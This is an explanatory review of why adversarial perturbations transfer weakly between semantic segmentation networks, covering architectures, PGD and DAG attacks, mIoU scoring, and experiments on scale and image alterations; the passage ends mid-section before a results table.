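# Why adversarial examples transfer poorly between semantic segmentation networks

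## What is a segmentation network, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

A semantic segmentation network is a neural network that assigns a class, such as road, car or sky, to every pixel of an image. Like image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, segmentation networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered with small changes to the pixel values to cause errors in the network's output. The attacker calculates these changes using a network whose weights they have. The attack transfers if the altered image also causes errors in the output of a different network, whose weights the attacker has never seen. Attacks often transfer poorly between segmentation networks. The proposed explanations involve particular parts of the networks and particular terms in the attack, so this report covers those first.

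### From image to label map

Most segmentation networks are adapted from image classifiers. A convolutional classifier slides filters over the image, each computing a weighted sum of the values in a small neighbourhood. Its layers gradually shrink the resulting grid of features (the feature map) until only one set of class scores remains. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, removed the final classification layer and rewrote the other layers that took the whole feature map as input as convolutions. The resulting network produces a coarse grid of class scores for an image of any size. An upsampling step enlarges that grid to the size of the image, and each pixel is assigned the class with the highest score. The reused part of the classifier is called the backbone and is usually VGG or ResNet. ResNet has shortcut connections that carry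 the signal past each block of layers.

The main weakness of this design, known as FCN, is its low resolution. A typical backbone shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each direction, so an image 500 pixels wide becomes a grid about 16 cells wide, and the label map is blurry when enlarged to full size. FCN reduces the blur by adding predictions from earlier, finer layers. The FCN-8s variant, used in many attack experiments, combines predictions at 1/32, 1/16 and 1/8 of the image's resolution.

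Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016), in *DeepLab*, took another route: they switched off the last shrinking steps, which leaves the feature map at 1/8 of the image's size. The later filters would then cover too small a part of the picture, and dilated convolution (these papers also call it atrous convolution) makes up for that by spacing the filter taps apart. In one dimension, with filter weights $w$ and a spacing, or rate, of $r$, the output at position $i$ is

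$$y[i]=\sum_k x[i+r\cdot k]\,w[k].$$

A filter $k$ cells wide then spans $k+(k-1)(r-1)$ cells. A 3×3 filter at rate 12 spans 25×25 cells and still has only nine weights.

Even so, a network whose filters have a wide reach may still make little use of the wider scene. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) shows a boat that an FCN labels as a car, because it looks like one and the network takes too little account of the river around it. The paper's network, PSPNet, adds context with a pyramid pooling module on top of a dilated ResNet. The module averages the feature map over the whole image and over grids of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 regions, stretches these averages to the map's size and stacks them onto the original features. A last convolution predicts each label from the combined features.

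DeepLab's context module runs several dilated convolutions in parallel on the same feature map, each with a different dilation rate, so that one branch picks up small objects and another large ones. *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation* (Chen, Papandreou and colleagues, 2017) describes the third version, which uses rates of 6, 12 and 18 alongside a 1×1 filter and an average over the whole image. Chen and colleagues added the average because at very large rates the outer weights of a 3×3 filter fall outside the feature map, so the filter in effect becomes 1×1. One version of the earlier DeepLab also runs the network on the image at three sizes and keeps the highest score at each position.

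*SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does without most of these components. Its backbone is a transformer, a network in which each position takes in a weighted mix of information from other positions, near or far. The backbone's four stages produce features at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the image's resolution. A light decoder made of linear layers brings the four feature maps to a common size, merges them and predicts the labels. In the largest model, the decoder holds at most 4% of the parameters. SegFormer has no separate context module because the backbone's last stage already draws on distant parts of the image. According to Xie and colleagues, the same decoder does badly on a convolutional backbone, whose last stage draws on too small an area of the image.

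The datasets Pascal VOC 2012 and Cityscapes recur throughout the attack literature. Pascal VOC 2012 consists of internet photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. It has 1,464 training images, which researchers usually extend to 10,582 with extra annotations, and 1,449 validation images. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes from 50 cities. Attack papers use 19 of its classes and its 500 validation images, each 2048×1024 pixels.

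### The attack

The standard attack reuses the quantity that training minimises. For each pixel, the cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so it is near zero for a confident correct label and large for a confident wrong one. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, write the per-pixel loss for an image $x$ of height $H$ and width $W$, with label map $Y$ and network $f$, as the average

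$$L(x,Y)=\frac{1}{H\times W}\sum_{i=1}^{H\times W}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x)_i,\,Y_i\big).$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the number, changing each pixel value by at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

The method that does that with the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient's sign at each pixel value shows whether increasing or decreasing that value would raise the loss, and the attacker changes the value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the image, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more. The method is based on the hypothesis that neural networks are close enough to linear for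 this to work.

They are not exactly linear, though, and the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to the gradient some distance away. The remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) credits Kurakin and colleagues with this iterative version. With step size $\alpha$, each step is

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t}L(x_t,Y))\big),$$

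where the clipping pulls any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the clean image back to the limit. Papers call this procedure iterative FGSM, BIM or projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits PGD to Madry and colleagues and counts random starting points among its features, whereas Gu and colleagues start from the clean image. The update is otherwise the same, and "PGD" will do for both.

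Typical settings are close to those of *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025), which uses a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and 20 steps of size 2. Four steps in the same direction take a pixel from its clean value to the limit, so most of the run goes into correcting directions. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 and puts the point at which the naked eye begins to notice the perturbation at about 4, so a budget of 8 is too large for the perturbation to be called imperceptible, as papers often do.

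The attacks described so far are untargeted, so they only have to make the labels wrong. A targeted attack chooses the wrong labels in advance and lowers the loss for them, so the plus sign in the update becomes a minus and the chosen labels replace the true ones. Arnab and colleagues follow the convention of choosing the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They also found that, with large budgets on Cityscapes, single-step attacks did more damage than iterative ones, even on the attacked network itself.

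The loss for attacking a segmentation network differs from the loss for attacking a classifier only in being averaged over the output pixels, but the attack has many more labels to change. An attack on a classifier succeeds once a single label changes. An attack on a segmentation network at DeepLab's usual input size of 513×513 pixels faces 263,169 labels, and changing a handful of them has no noticeable effect. The attacker can alter the same three colour values per pixel in both cases, but must now use them to change many labels at once. Because the loss is an average, its gradient is also an average. Each value in the image therefore gets one direction, which combines the contributions of all the output pixels that depend on it, and some of those contributions cancel. Gu and colleagues noticed that perturbations against classifiers tend to look like random noise, while those against segmentation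 networks form visible patterns. They guess that fooling so many pixels at once requires a pattern.

### Surrogate and target

In a white-box attack, the attacker tests the perturbation on the same network that supplied the gradients. This is a useful worst case, and the attack usually degrades the network's predictions severely. But it requires the network's weights, which outsiders rarely have.

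In the transfer setting, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate network and gives the altered image to the target network, which someone else may have trained and which may have a different architecture. Under Park and colleagues' strict threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and may do, the attacker never sees the target's weights or gradients, and the altered image must stay within the budget and remain a valid image. Transfer also requires no queries to the target, whereas another family of black-box attacks runs many inputs through the target and uses its outputs to infer a useful direction for the perturbation.

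The experiments give the attacker two advantages that the threat model does not suggest. First, the loss uses the true label map $Y$, which the dataset supplies but a real attacker would have to estimate, for instance from the surrogate's output on the clean image. Second, the surrogate and target normally share a training set, so they have the same list of classes and were trained on the same kind of image.

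### Measuring the damage

Counting correct pixels would be a poor measure, because a network can score well by getting the road right and missing every pedestrian. The standard measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class it takes the pixels that truly belong to the class and the pixels that the network assigned to it, and divides their overlap by their union. With $n_{ij}$ for the number of pixels of class $i$ that the network labels as class $j$, $t_i$ for the number of pixels truly in class $i$, and $N$ classes, Long and colleagues give it as

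$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{n_{ii}}{t_i+\sum_j n_{ji}-n_{ii}}.$$

Take an image of 16 pixels with two classes, road (R) and car (C):

| True labels | Output on the clean image | Output on the attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| R R R R | R R R R | R R R R |
| R R R R | R R R R | C C R R |
| R C C R | R C C R | R C R R |
| R C C R | R R C R | R R R C |

On the clean image the network misses one car pixel. For road, the overlap is 12 pixels and the union 13, which gives 92.3%. For car, the overlap is 3 and the union 4, which gives 75%. The mIoU is the average of the two, 83.7%.

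On the attacked image, the network still labels 9 of the 12 road pixels correctly, but only 1 of the 4 car pixels. The union for road is 15 pixels, made up of the 12 true road pixels and the 3 car pixels labeled as road, so the IoU for road is 9/15, or 60%. The union for car is 7 pixels, so its IoU is 1/7, or 14.3%. The mIoU is the average of the two, 37.1%. Pixel accuracy drops only from 94% to 63%, since 10 of the 16 pixels are still correct. The mIoU falls much further because it gives the small car class the same weight as the large road class.

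Retained mIoU is the attacked score divided by the clean score, here 37.1/83.7, or 44%. Arnab and colleagues introduced it to segmentation as the IoU ratio, computing both scores over the whole dataset rather than image by image. Dividing by the clean score matters when targets have different clean scores. On clean Pascal VOC images, the FCN in Park and colleagues' tests scores 59.80% and their DeepLabv3 scores 82.88%. If an attack lowered both to 45%, the FCN would retain about 75% of its clean score and the DeepLabv3 about 54%.

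The scores in these tables measure how well the target still works after the attack, so a low score means good transfer and a high score means the perturbation had little effect outside the surrogate. Suppose that the 16-pixel outputs above came from a target, and that the same perturbation left only two road pixels correct on a surrogate with the same clean score. The surrogate's mIoU would be 6.3%, giving it a retained share of 7%, compared with 44% for the target. The target's 44% is the measure of transfer, because the surrogate's 7% shows only that the white-box attack worked.

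The mIoU also hardly falls when a perturbation changes only the labels along the outlines of objects. Long and colleagues shrank the true label maps of Pascal images by a factor of 8, enlarged them again and scored the result against the originals. The mIoU was still 96.4%, and even shrinking by a factor of 32 left it at 86.1%. A large drop therefore means that whole regions have changed class.

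## Do attacks on segmentation networks transfer less than attacks on classifiers?

Attacks on segmentation networks probably transfer less than attacks on classifiers, but few experiments test this. Plenty of data shows that attacks on segmentation networks lose much of their effect on a second network, though the loss varies enormously between pairs of networks. Attacks on classifiers also weaken when they transfer, so this loss alone doesn't show that segmentation is different. Only two of the studies below tested attacks on both kinds of network, and their conclusions were nearly opposite.

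### Transfer within and between architectures

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced an attack called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) and published some of the earliest transfer results for segmentation networks. (This is not the group behind SegFormer, whose first author is also a Xie.)

DAG gives every pixel a particular wrong class to move towards. For each image it draws a random reassignment of the classes, so that all the dog pixels might have to become train pixels and all the person pixels sofa pixels. Write $f_c(X,n)$ for the network's raw score for class $c$ at pixel $n$ of image $X$, before the scores become probabilities. With $l_n$ for the true class and $l'_n$ for the assigned wrong one, DAG changes the image to lower

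$$L=\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(X,n)-f_{l'_n}(X,n)\big].$$

At each step, DAG takes the sum over only the pixels the network still labels correctly. It computes the gradient of that sum, rescales it so that the largest change to any pixel value is 0.5, and moves the image in the direction that lowers the sum. It stops when no pixel has its correct label, or after 200 steps. Xie and colleagues left background pixels out of the attack.

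They tested the perturbations on 736 Pascal VOC images. The surrogates were FCNs with two backbones, VGG and the older, smaller AlexNet. Each came in two copies, one trained on 9,610 images and the other on 10,582. Two DeepLab networks served only as targets. Converted to retained mIoU, the results for one copy of each surrogate are:

| Target | Attack from FCN-AlexNet | Attack from FCN-VGG |
|---|---|---|
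| FCN-AlexNet | 8% (white-box) | 96% |
| FCN-AlexNet, other copy | 16% | 97% |
| FCN-VGG | 99% | 6% (white-box) |
| FCN-VGG, other copy | 99% | 24% |
| DeepLab-VGG | 99% | 64% |
| DeepLab-ResNet101 | 99% | 97% |

The attack remained mostly effective between copies of one architecture but had almost no effect between different architectures, except from FCN-VGG to DeepLab-VGG, which have the same backbone. A shared backbone also helped the attack more than a shared task in a further test with object detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. On another set of images, a perturbation computed on a detector with a VGG backbone cut FCN-VGG's score from 54.87% to 43.06%, while one from FCN-AlexNet, another segmentation network, only cut it to 54.08%.

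Xie and colleagues infer that different architectures yield roughly orthogonal perturbations, so each one moves the image in directions that barely affect the other network's output. If so, the sum of two perturbations should fool both networks. The sum of an AlexNet and a VGG perturbation did, reducing the two networks to 4.83% and 4.23% mIoU, about as low as each scored under its own perturbation alone. DeepLab-ResNet101, which was not used to make either perturbation, kept 96% of its score.

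I would not take the 99% figures as typical of segmentation attacks, because DAG stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate, so its perturbations are tiny. The perceptibility scores in the paper work out to a typical change of about 0.4 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later compared DAG and PGD from a DeepLabv3, giving each attack 10 steps and a perturbation limit of 8. On Pascal VOC, a DeepLabv3+ (a later version with an added decoder) retained 80% of its clean score under DAG and 54% under PGD. Judging by the image-quality scores, DAG's perturbations were about half the size of PGD's. The weakness was not specific to segmentation, since DAG also transferred badly between detectors with different backbones. In one such pair, the target kept 95% of its clean score.

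The copies shared some training images, which seems to have helped attacks transfer between them. When Xie and colleagues used detectors with strictly separate training sets, the targets retained 45% and 52% of their clean scores, compared with 36% and 22% in comparable pairs whose training sets overlapped.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks transfer between networks with the same architecture. They trained three copies of DRN-D-22, a ResNet with dilated convolutions, from different initial weights. They attacked each copy with DAG and with Houdini, which uses a different loss, and tested the resulting images on the other two.

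Both attacks were targeted, and the target was a label map in the shape of Hello Kitty. The network that supplied the gradients assigned the target label to at least 96% of the pixels in every attacked image. Xiao and colleagues report that the attack rarely transferred to the other copies. They ran the same kind of three-by-three comparison on two more architectures, on a second dataset of driving scenes, and with other targets, including a map with a single class everywhere.

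This experiment scored transfer differently from the DAG experiments, in which copies of one architecture fooled each other easily, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Xie and colleagues compared the target's output with the true labels, so any wrong label counted as damage. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the attacker's chosen map appeared in the target's output, leaving out pixels where the chosen label was already the true one. If a perturbation made the second network label the road as sky when the attacker had asked for a cat, that counted as a failure to transfer. They therefore found that the chosen map did not transfer, but the second network's output may still have been badly wrong.

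The starting weights may also matter. An FCN normally starts from a pre-trained classifier, so two copies with the same backbone probably started from the same weights and stayed fairly similar. Xiao and colleagues deliberately gave their copies different starting weights. Neither paper varies the starting weights and the scoring separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Xiao and colleagues conjecture that attacks transfer poorly because a perturbation may concentrate on certain regions of the image, and networks may differ in how they use a pixel's surroundings to label it. A perturbation that exploits one network's use of context would then fail to exploit another's.

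The main experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives this conjecture some indirect support. They cut two overlapping patches from an image, ran the network on each patch separately and compared the labels in the overlap. The two outputs mostly agreed on clean images but not on attacked ones. With five or more pairs of patches, this disagreement separated attacked from clean Cityscapes images almost perfectly. So a perturbation's effect depends heavily on its surroundings, even in the network the attacker computed it for. But they did not measure whether two networks use the same surroundings differently, which the conjecture requires, and they left the cause of the weak transfer to future work.

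### Plain attacks in later studies

He et al. open their paper with a single street scene on which a PGD attack ruins DeepLabv3's output but leaves DeepLabv3+'s largely intact. They describe this as a failure to transfer and give it as a main reason for their work. In their own results over the whole Cityscapes dataset, however, the same kind of attack removes 61% of DeepLabv3+'s score, so it does transfer to a large extent.

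In their tests, transfer between two networks depended heavily on which one the attack was made on. On Pascal VOC, an attack made on DeepLabv3 left an FCN with 87% of its clean score, while an attack made on the FCN left DeepLabv3 with only 26%. Reporting a single transfer figure for a pair of architectures would hide this difference.

Two 2025 papers, the FSPGD paper by Park and colleagues and *SegTrans* by Song, Zhou and colleagues, include plain PGD as a baseline for their own methods. *SegTrans* describes existing transfer between segmentation networks as poor. It defines attack success rate as the fall in mIoU in percentage points, so a "success rate" of 39% means that mIoU fell by 39 points, not that 39% of attacks succeeded. The table below converts the *SegTrans* figures, and those of the other studies, to retained mIoU. In every row, the surrogate has a ResNet50 backbone, the target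 has a ResNet101 backbone, and the attack is plain PGD with a budget of about 8.

| Study | Surrogate and target | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2021 | PSPNet to PSPNet | 47% | 38% |
| He and colleagues, 2023 | DeepLabv3 to DeepLabv3+ | 54% | 39% |
| Park and colleagues, 2025 | PSPNet to PSPNet | 70% | 29% |
| Song and colleagues, 2025 | PSPNet to DeepLabv3+ | 48% | 40% |

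Where these studies also report the white-box result, the surrogate retained between 1% and 13% of its score, so there is still a gap between surrogate and target. But "poor transfer" here means that the target keeps roughly 30% to 70% of its score, and losing 60% of its mIoU would be a serious problem for a driving system. The two studies of the same PSPNet pair also disagree noticeably on Pascal VOC, perhaps partly because Gu and colleagues picked the number of steps that worked best on the targets.

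Attacks transfer less well when the surrogate and target have less similar backbones. In a second set of tests by Song and colleagues, the target was a PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone. The surrogates probably used the much smaller MobileNet, based on matching entries in the full results. PGD left the target with 65% to 79% of its clean score across the two datasets. Attacks by He and colleagues from a MobileNet surrogate on Cityscapes left about the same share, 61% and 71%. When Park and colleagues attacked the transformer network SegFormer from a PSPNet, it kept 81%.

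*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) gives Cityscapes scores of 3.43% for an attack on a PSPNet with a ResNet50 backbone and 24.18% for the same attack on the ResNet101 version. These scores should not count as a separate confirmation of Gu and colleagues' results. Both match theirs to the second decimal, and the paper uses their attack settings, so it probably reprinted the numbers.

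### Did the attackers ask for too much?

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones because they must produce a particular wrong label, not just any wrong label. A targeted attack's success rate therefore can't exceed the rate at which it causes errors. If the early segmentation attacks were targeted and the classifier attacks people compare them with were not, some of the supposed difference between the tasks would come from the difference in goals.

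This worry applies fully to Xiao and colleagues, who tried to make the network output a specific picture and scored the attack on whether it appeared. It applies only partly to DAG, which pushes each pixel towards an assigned wrong class but drops the pixel from the loss once it has left the true class. Xie and colleagues also scored DAG as an untargeted attack. Aiming at an arbitrary class may still tie the perturbation more closely to the surrogate than moving away from the true class does, but they did not test this. Arnab and colleagues, who found that attacks often fail when a network processes the image at another scale, used both targeted and untargeted attacks.

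The PGD attacks in the table above are all untargeted, yet the networks they were transferred to still kept a large part of their scores. So targeting can't fully explain weak transfer between segmentation networks. It could still explain much of the contrast with classifiers, because some of the main evidence came from targeted attacks when that contrast became a standard claim.

Xiao and colleagues ran a control that addresses part of this objection. They trained classifiers with the same architectures, again in three copies with different initial weights, and attacked them with targeted iterative FGSM. The classifiers' adversarial examples transferred well. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that the weak transfer between segmentation networks comes from the nature of segmentation and not from the particular architectures.

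The control shows that a targeted attack can transfer between networks of these designs. It is much weaker evidence about segmentation, because much else changed along with the task. The classifiers worked on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), which each have ten classes and images about 30 pixels wide. The attacker needed to change one label to one of nine others. A full Cityscapes image has about two million labels to change, and in the Hello Kitty runs the new labels had to form a picture. The attack algorithm also differed. A closer control would use classifiers trained on large photographs and run the same attack on both tasks.

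### Accuracy and mIoU are different scales

Gu and colleagues came closer to that design. They ran untargeted attacks with the same budget and step size on ImageNet classifiers and on segmentation networks built on the same families of backbone. For the classifiers, they computed perturbations on networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50 and tested them on others, including GoogLeNet and MobileNet, using 10,000 validation images. They reject the view that segmentation attacks are hard to transfer. They argue that earlier attackers used an unsuitable number of steps and ignored scale, and that an attack that corrects both transfers well.

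Their experiments can't show whether segmentation attacks transfer less, though, because they measured classifiers by accuracy and segmentation networks by mIoU. A target classifier at 40% accuracy and a target segmentation network at 40% mIoU are not equally degraded.

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Suppose that both networks are perfect on clean images and that the attack makes a share $p$ of the labels wrong. The classifier's accuracy is then $1-p$. For the segmentation network, suppose also that all classes cover equally many pixels and that the errors spread evenly over them. Each class loses a share $p$ of its own pixels and gains the same number of wrong ones from other classes, so the overlap shrinks to $1-p$ while the union grows to $1+p$:

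$$\mathrm{mIoU}=\frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

When a third of the labels are wrong, accuracy is 67% and mIoU is 50%; when half are wrong, accuracy is 50% and mIoU is 33%. Treating the two scales as equivalent therefore makes the segmentation attack seem to transfer better than it did. Under these assumptions, the 70% retained mIoU that Park and colleagues found on Pascal VOC corresponds to only about 18% of the pixels being wrong. A classifier with the same share of errors would have 82% accuracy.

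Classes in real images differ in size, which can reverse the bias. Suppose background covers 70% of the pixels in a dataset with Pascal VOC's 21 classes, and an attack changes the predicted label of every background pixel to sofa and leaves the rest alone. Only 30% of the pixels are still correct, but the mIoU is at least 90% because 19 of the 21 classes are untouched. Pixel accuracy and mIoU therefore can't be converted into each other without knowing which pixels changed and what labels they received.

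The two tasks also differ in what counts as fooling a network. Practically every attack on a segmentation network would transfer if one wrong pixel were enough, and practically none would if the attacker had to change every pixel. Retained mIoU is a reasonable compromise between these extremes, but it is not comparable with the yes-or-no outcome for a classifier.

The obvious remedy is to compare the segmentation networks' pixel accuracy with the classifiers' accuracy, each relative to its clean score. The surrogates should share a backbone, and the experimenter should fix the number of attack steps without looking at the targets. Gu and colleagues had most of the necessary networks, and the extra calculation would have been trivial if they had saved the outputs.

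Part of Xiao and colleagues' study measures both tasks on nearly the same scale. When the attacker's target was a single class over the whole image, they scored the segmentation attack by the share of pixels assigned that class. They scored attacks on classifiers by the share of images assigned the chosen class. Both scores are the fraction of labels that matched the attacker's target, and the single-class target did not require the segmentation network to reproduce a picture. Although the data and attack algorithms differed between the two tasks, this is the best evidence I know of in these studies that segmentation attacks transfer less.

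The claim that attacks on segmentation networks transfer less has fairly good support if it means that an attacker who wants one particular output will seldom get it from a second segmentation network. For attackers who only want to cause errors, the data shows only that, between segmentation networks, plain PGD does much less damage to the target than to the surrogate, and that the drop is larger when the backbones differ more. It is still unclear from these experiments whether attacks on classifiers would lose less of their effect under equal conditions. Song and colleagues argue that they should, because a segmentation network can use a motorcycle to recognise the person riding it even after an attack has disturbed the person's pixels. That is plausible, but they tested no classifiers.

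## Does the attack fail because networks process images at different scales?

Song and colleagues attribute weak transfer to context and to differences between the features that the surrogate and the target compute. Arnab and colleagues had already proposed a simpler cause, the size at which a network processes the image. In their experiments, published in 2017 and 2018, a perturbation computed at one image size had very little effect at another, even when the network's weights were the same. But accounting for size barely improved transfer to other architectures, so scale explains little of why attacks failed between the networks they tested.

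### Why size could matter

A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so when an object moves across the image, its features move with it and stay roughly the same. But the filters have a fixed size, so if the image shrinks by half and a wheel goes from 40 pixels wide to 20, they cover a different pattern. Convolutional networks are therefore not scale invariant, meaning that their output changes when the same image is resized.

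Shrinking a clean image reduces segmentation accuracy only modestly. Arnab and colleagues tested DeepLab v2 with a ResNet backbone on Pascal VOC. It scored 73.3% mIoU on full-size images, 71.9% on the same images at 75% of their width and height, and 67.8% at 50%. Real objects come in many sizes, so the network probably learns to handle most of them during training. The attacker, however, tunes a perturbation to the features that the network computes at only one size, and Arnab and colleagues hypothesised that it would lose much of its effect at any other size.

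DeepLab v2 is convenient for testing this because of the version that processes the image at three sizes, here 50%, 75% and 100% of full size. The three branches share their weights, so they amount to one network applied three times. The network enlarges their grids of class scores to a common size and, for each class $c$ at each pixel $i$, keeps the highest score, an operation called max-pooling:

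$$s_c(i)=\max_{r\in\{0.5,\,0.75,\,1\}} s_c^{(r)}(i).$$

Chen and colleagues designed this multiscale processing to help with unusually large or small objects, but it requires computing every feature three times. In tests by Arnab and colleagues, it raised the score on clean images slightly, to 73.9%.

Max-pooling can also protect the network from an attack on one branch. Suppose the attacker has fooled only the full-size branch, which gives a dog pixel a score of 6 for sofa and 1 for dog, while the half-size branch still gives 8 for dog and 2 for sofa. Dog wins by 8 to 6. But if the fooled branch gave sofa a score of 10, sofa would win by 10 to 8.

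### One network at several sizes

Arnab and colleagues computed perturbations on each branch alone and on the full three-branch network, then tested each perturbation on all four configurations. They used 346 Pascal VOC images and a perturbation budget of 8. Their iterative attack targeted the least likely class and took ten steps of size 1. The table gives retained mIoU in percent.

| DeepLab v2 tested at | Perturbation made at 50% | Made at 75% | Made at 100% | Made on all three |
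|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 92.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 75% | 99.5 | 17.9 | 89.9 | 20.4 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 79.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| All three | 99.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

A network attacked with a perturbation made at full size keeps 15.5% of its score at that size and 96.9% at half size. In absolute terms, shrinking the attacked image by half before labelling it raises the network's score from about 11% mIoU to about 66%. The attack weakens gradually as the image shrinks, doing somewhat more damage at 75% size than at 50%. The network's weights are the same at every size, so differences in training or architecture can't explain why the attack weakens.

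The experiment doesn't show exactly how resizing defeats the attack. Shrinking an image merges or drops pixels, which may erase part of a fine-grained perturbation before it reaches the network's first filter. Conversely, an attacker who computes the perturbation through a shrinking step may leave the dropped pixels almost unchanged, so the perturbation would be weak at full size. Arnab and colleagues attribute the failure to large changes in the network's features, but did not separate these from the effects of resampling.

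In the last column, perturbations made on the three-branch network also work very well against the single branches, which shows that one perturbation can work at three sizes at once. Arnab and colleagues count these as black-box attacks, but that label is too generous because the attacker never had to fool a separately trained network. The three-branch network contains all the single branches, with the same weights, so its gradients already include theirs.

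The pattern barely changed when Arnab and colleagues ran the iterative attack untargeted, so targeting doesn't explain the result. The untargeted perturbation made at full size left 18.6% at that size, 88.6% at 75% and 97.0% at 50%. The one made on all three branches left between 22.0% and 39.2%, so it was somewhat weaker than the targeted version.

DeepLab v2 is trained at all three sizes at once, but this does not explain why perturbations transfer poorly between sizes. Arnab and colleagues trained FCN8, with a VGG backbone, at one size only and added the other sizes at test time, and it behaved almost exactly like DeepLab v2. Under the targeted iterative attack, a perturbation made at full size left FCN8 with 15.3% of its score at that size, 77.8% at 75% and 96.9% at 50%. A perturbation made on all three sizes left it with between 17.5% and 21.9%.

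The evidence is less settled on how well a multiscale network resists a perturbation made at full size. DeepLab v2 kept 91.9% of its score and FCN8 kept 85.2%. When Gu and colleagues repeated the cross-scale test in 2021, half-size images again weakened the attack, but combining several sizes gave almost no protection. Wrong scores would produce that result if they were the highest across the sizes, but it isn't clear that this happened.

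The maximum also affects the attacker's gradient, because the gradient for a class score passes back only through the branch that supplied it. A single large step therefore mainly targets the branches that supply the maximum on the clean image. When Arnab and colleagues attacked the three-branch network with one-step FGSM, the full-size branch kept 37.2% of its score and the half-size branch kept 60.3%. When they replaced the maximum with an average, which sends some gradient through every branch, the figures were nearly equal at 51.7% and 48.8%. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can target another branch once the first no longer supplies the maximum. This probably explains why ten small steps damaged all three branches.

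### Blur, compression and colour changes

Scale turns out to be one of several changes that weaken an attack. In a longer version of the paper, Arnab and colleagues altered the attacked images in four other ways before giving them to the three-branch DeepLab v2:

- JPEG compression at a random quality between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur of random strength, mild enough to keep every object recognisable
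- random shifts in colour at each pixel
- conversion to greyscale with random weights for red, green and blue

None of these changed the score on clean images by more than about two points, yet all of them helped against the targeted iterative attack. The attack cut mIoU from 73.9% to 15.5%, and compressing the attacked image raised it to 47.7%.

The protection mostly disappeared once the attacker prepared for it. At each step, the prepared attack draws ten random versions of the alteration, computes the gradient through each, and averages them. With $T$ for a random alteration and $y_{ll}$ for the least likely classes, the update becomes

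$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(x_t-\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}_{T}\,\nabla_{x_t}L(f(T(x_t)),y_{ll})\big)\big).$$

JPEG compression has no useful gradient because it rounds values. Arnab and colleagues therefore computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged, and the attack still worked. The next table gives mIoU itself, in percent, for the plain attack and three kinds of prepared attack.

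| Alteration before the network | Plain attack | Prepared for this alteration | Prepared for JPEG | Prepared for greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – | 11.6 | 24.4 |
| JPEG | 47.7 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 17.4 |
| Blur | 43.5 | 18.4 | 31.6 | 22.4 |
| Colour shifts | 33.5 | 15.7 | 39.9 | 16.3 |
| Greyscale | 25.2 | 13.6 | 50.0 | 13.6 |

Preparing for the wrong alteration can weaken an attack. The attack prepared for JPEG left 50.0% on greyscale images, about twice as much as the plain attack. Preparing for greyscale worked well in all cases. Arnab and colleagues leave the reason open, but it may be that a perturbation that survives the loss of colour can't depend on a particular balance between the colour channels.

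Comparing several alterations also helped to test a claim from earlier work on classifiers, which had suggested that JPEG compression has a special ability to pull an attacked image back towards natural images. Blur and colour shifts also weakened the attack, though they have no obvious ability of that kind. It seems more likely that a perturbation depends on the exact pixels it was computed from, so that many changes which are harmless to a clean image make it less effective.

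The same weakness appears with printed objects. Arnab and colleagues cite an experiment by Lu and colleagues, who photographed traffic signs from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, computed perturbations from the photographs and printed the results. Each printed sign fooled an object detector at the distance where its photograph was taken but not at the other distance. Later attackers produced objects that work at several distances by including changes of scale in the computation.

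Random resizing has also been used to defend classifiers. In the published version of their paper, Arnab and colleagues predicted that attacks computed at several sizes would defeat this defence, and in the longer version they report that other researchers had since confirmed it. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) uses the same idea, averaging gradients computed at several resolutions of an image to get the perturbation.

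### From one architecture to another

If attacks fail to transfer between architectures because of a mismatch in scale, an attack that works at several sizes should transfer much better. Arnab and colleagues tested this by applying the DeepLab v2 perturbations to networks with separate weights. Each cell below gives the retained mIoU in percent, first for a perturbation made at full size and then for one made on all three sizes. The untargeted iterative figures come from the supplement, which omits FCN8 with a ResNet backbone.

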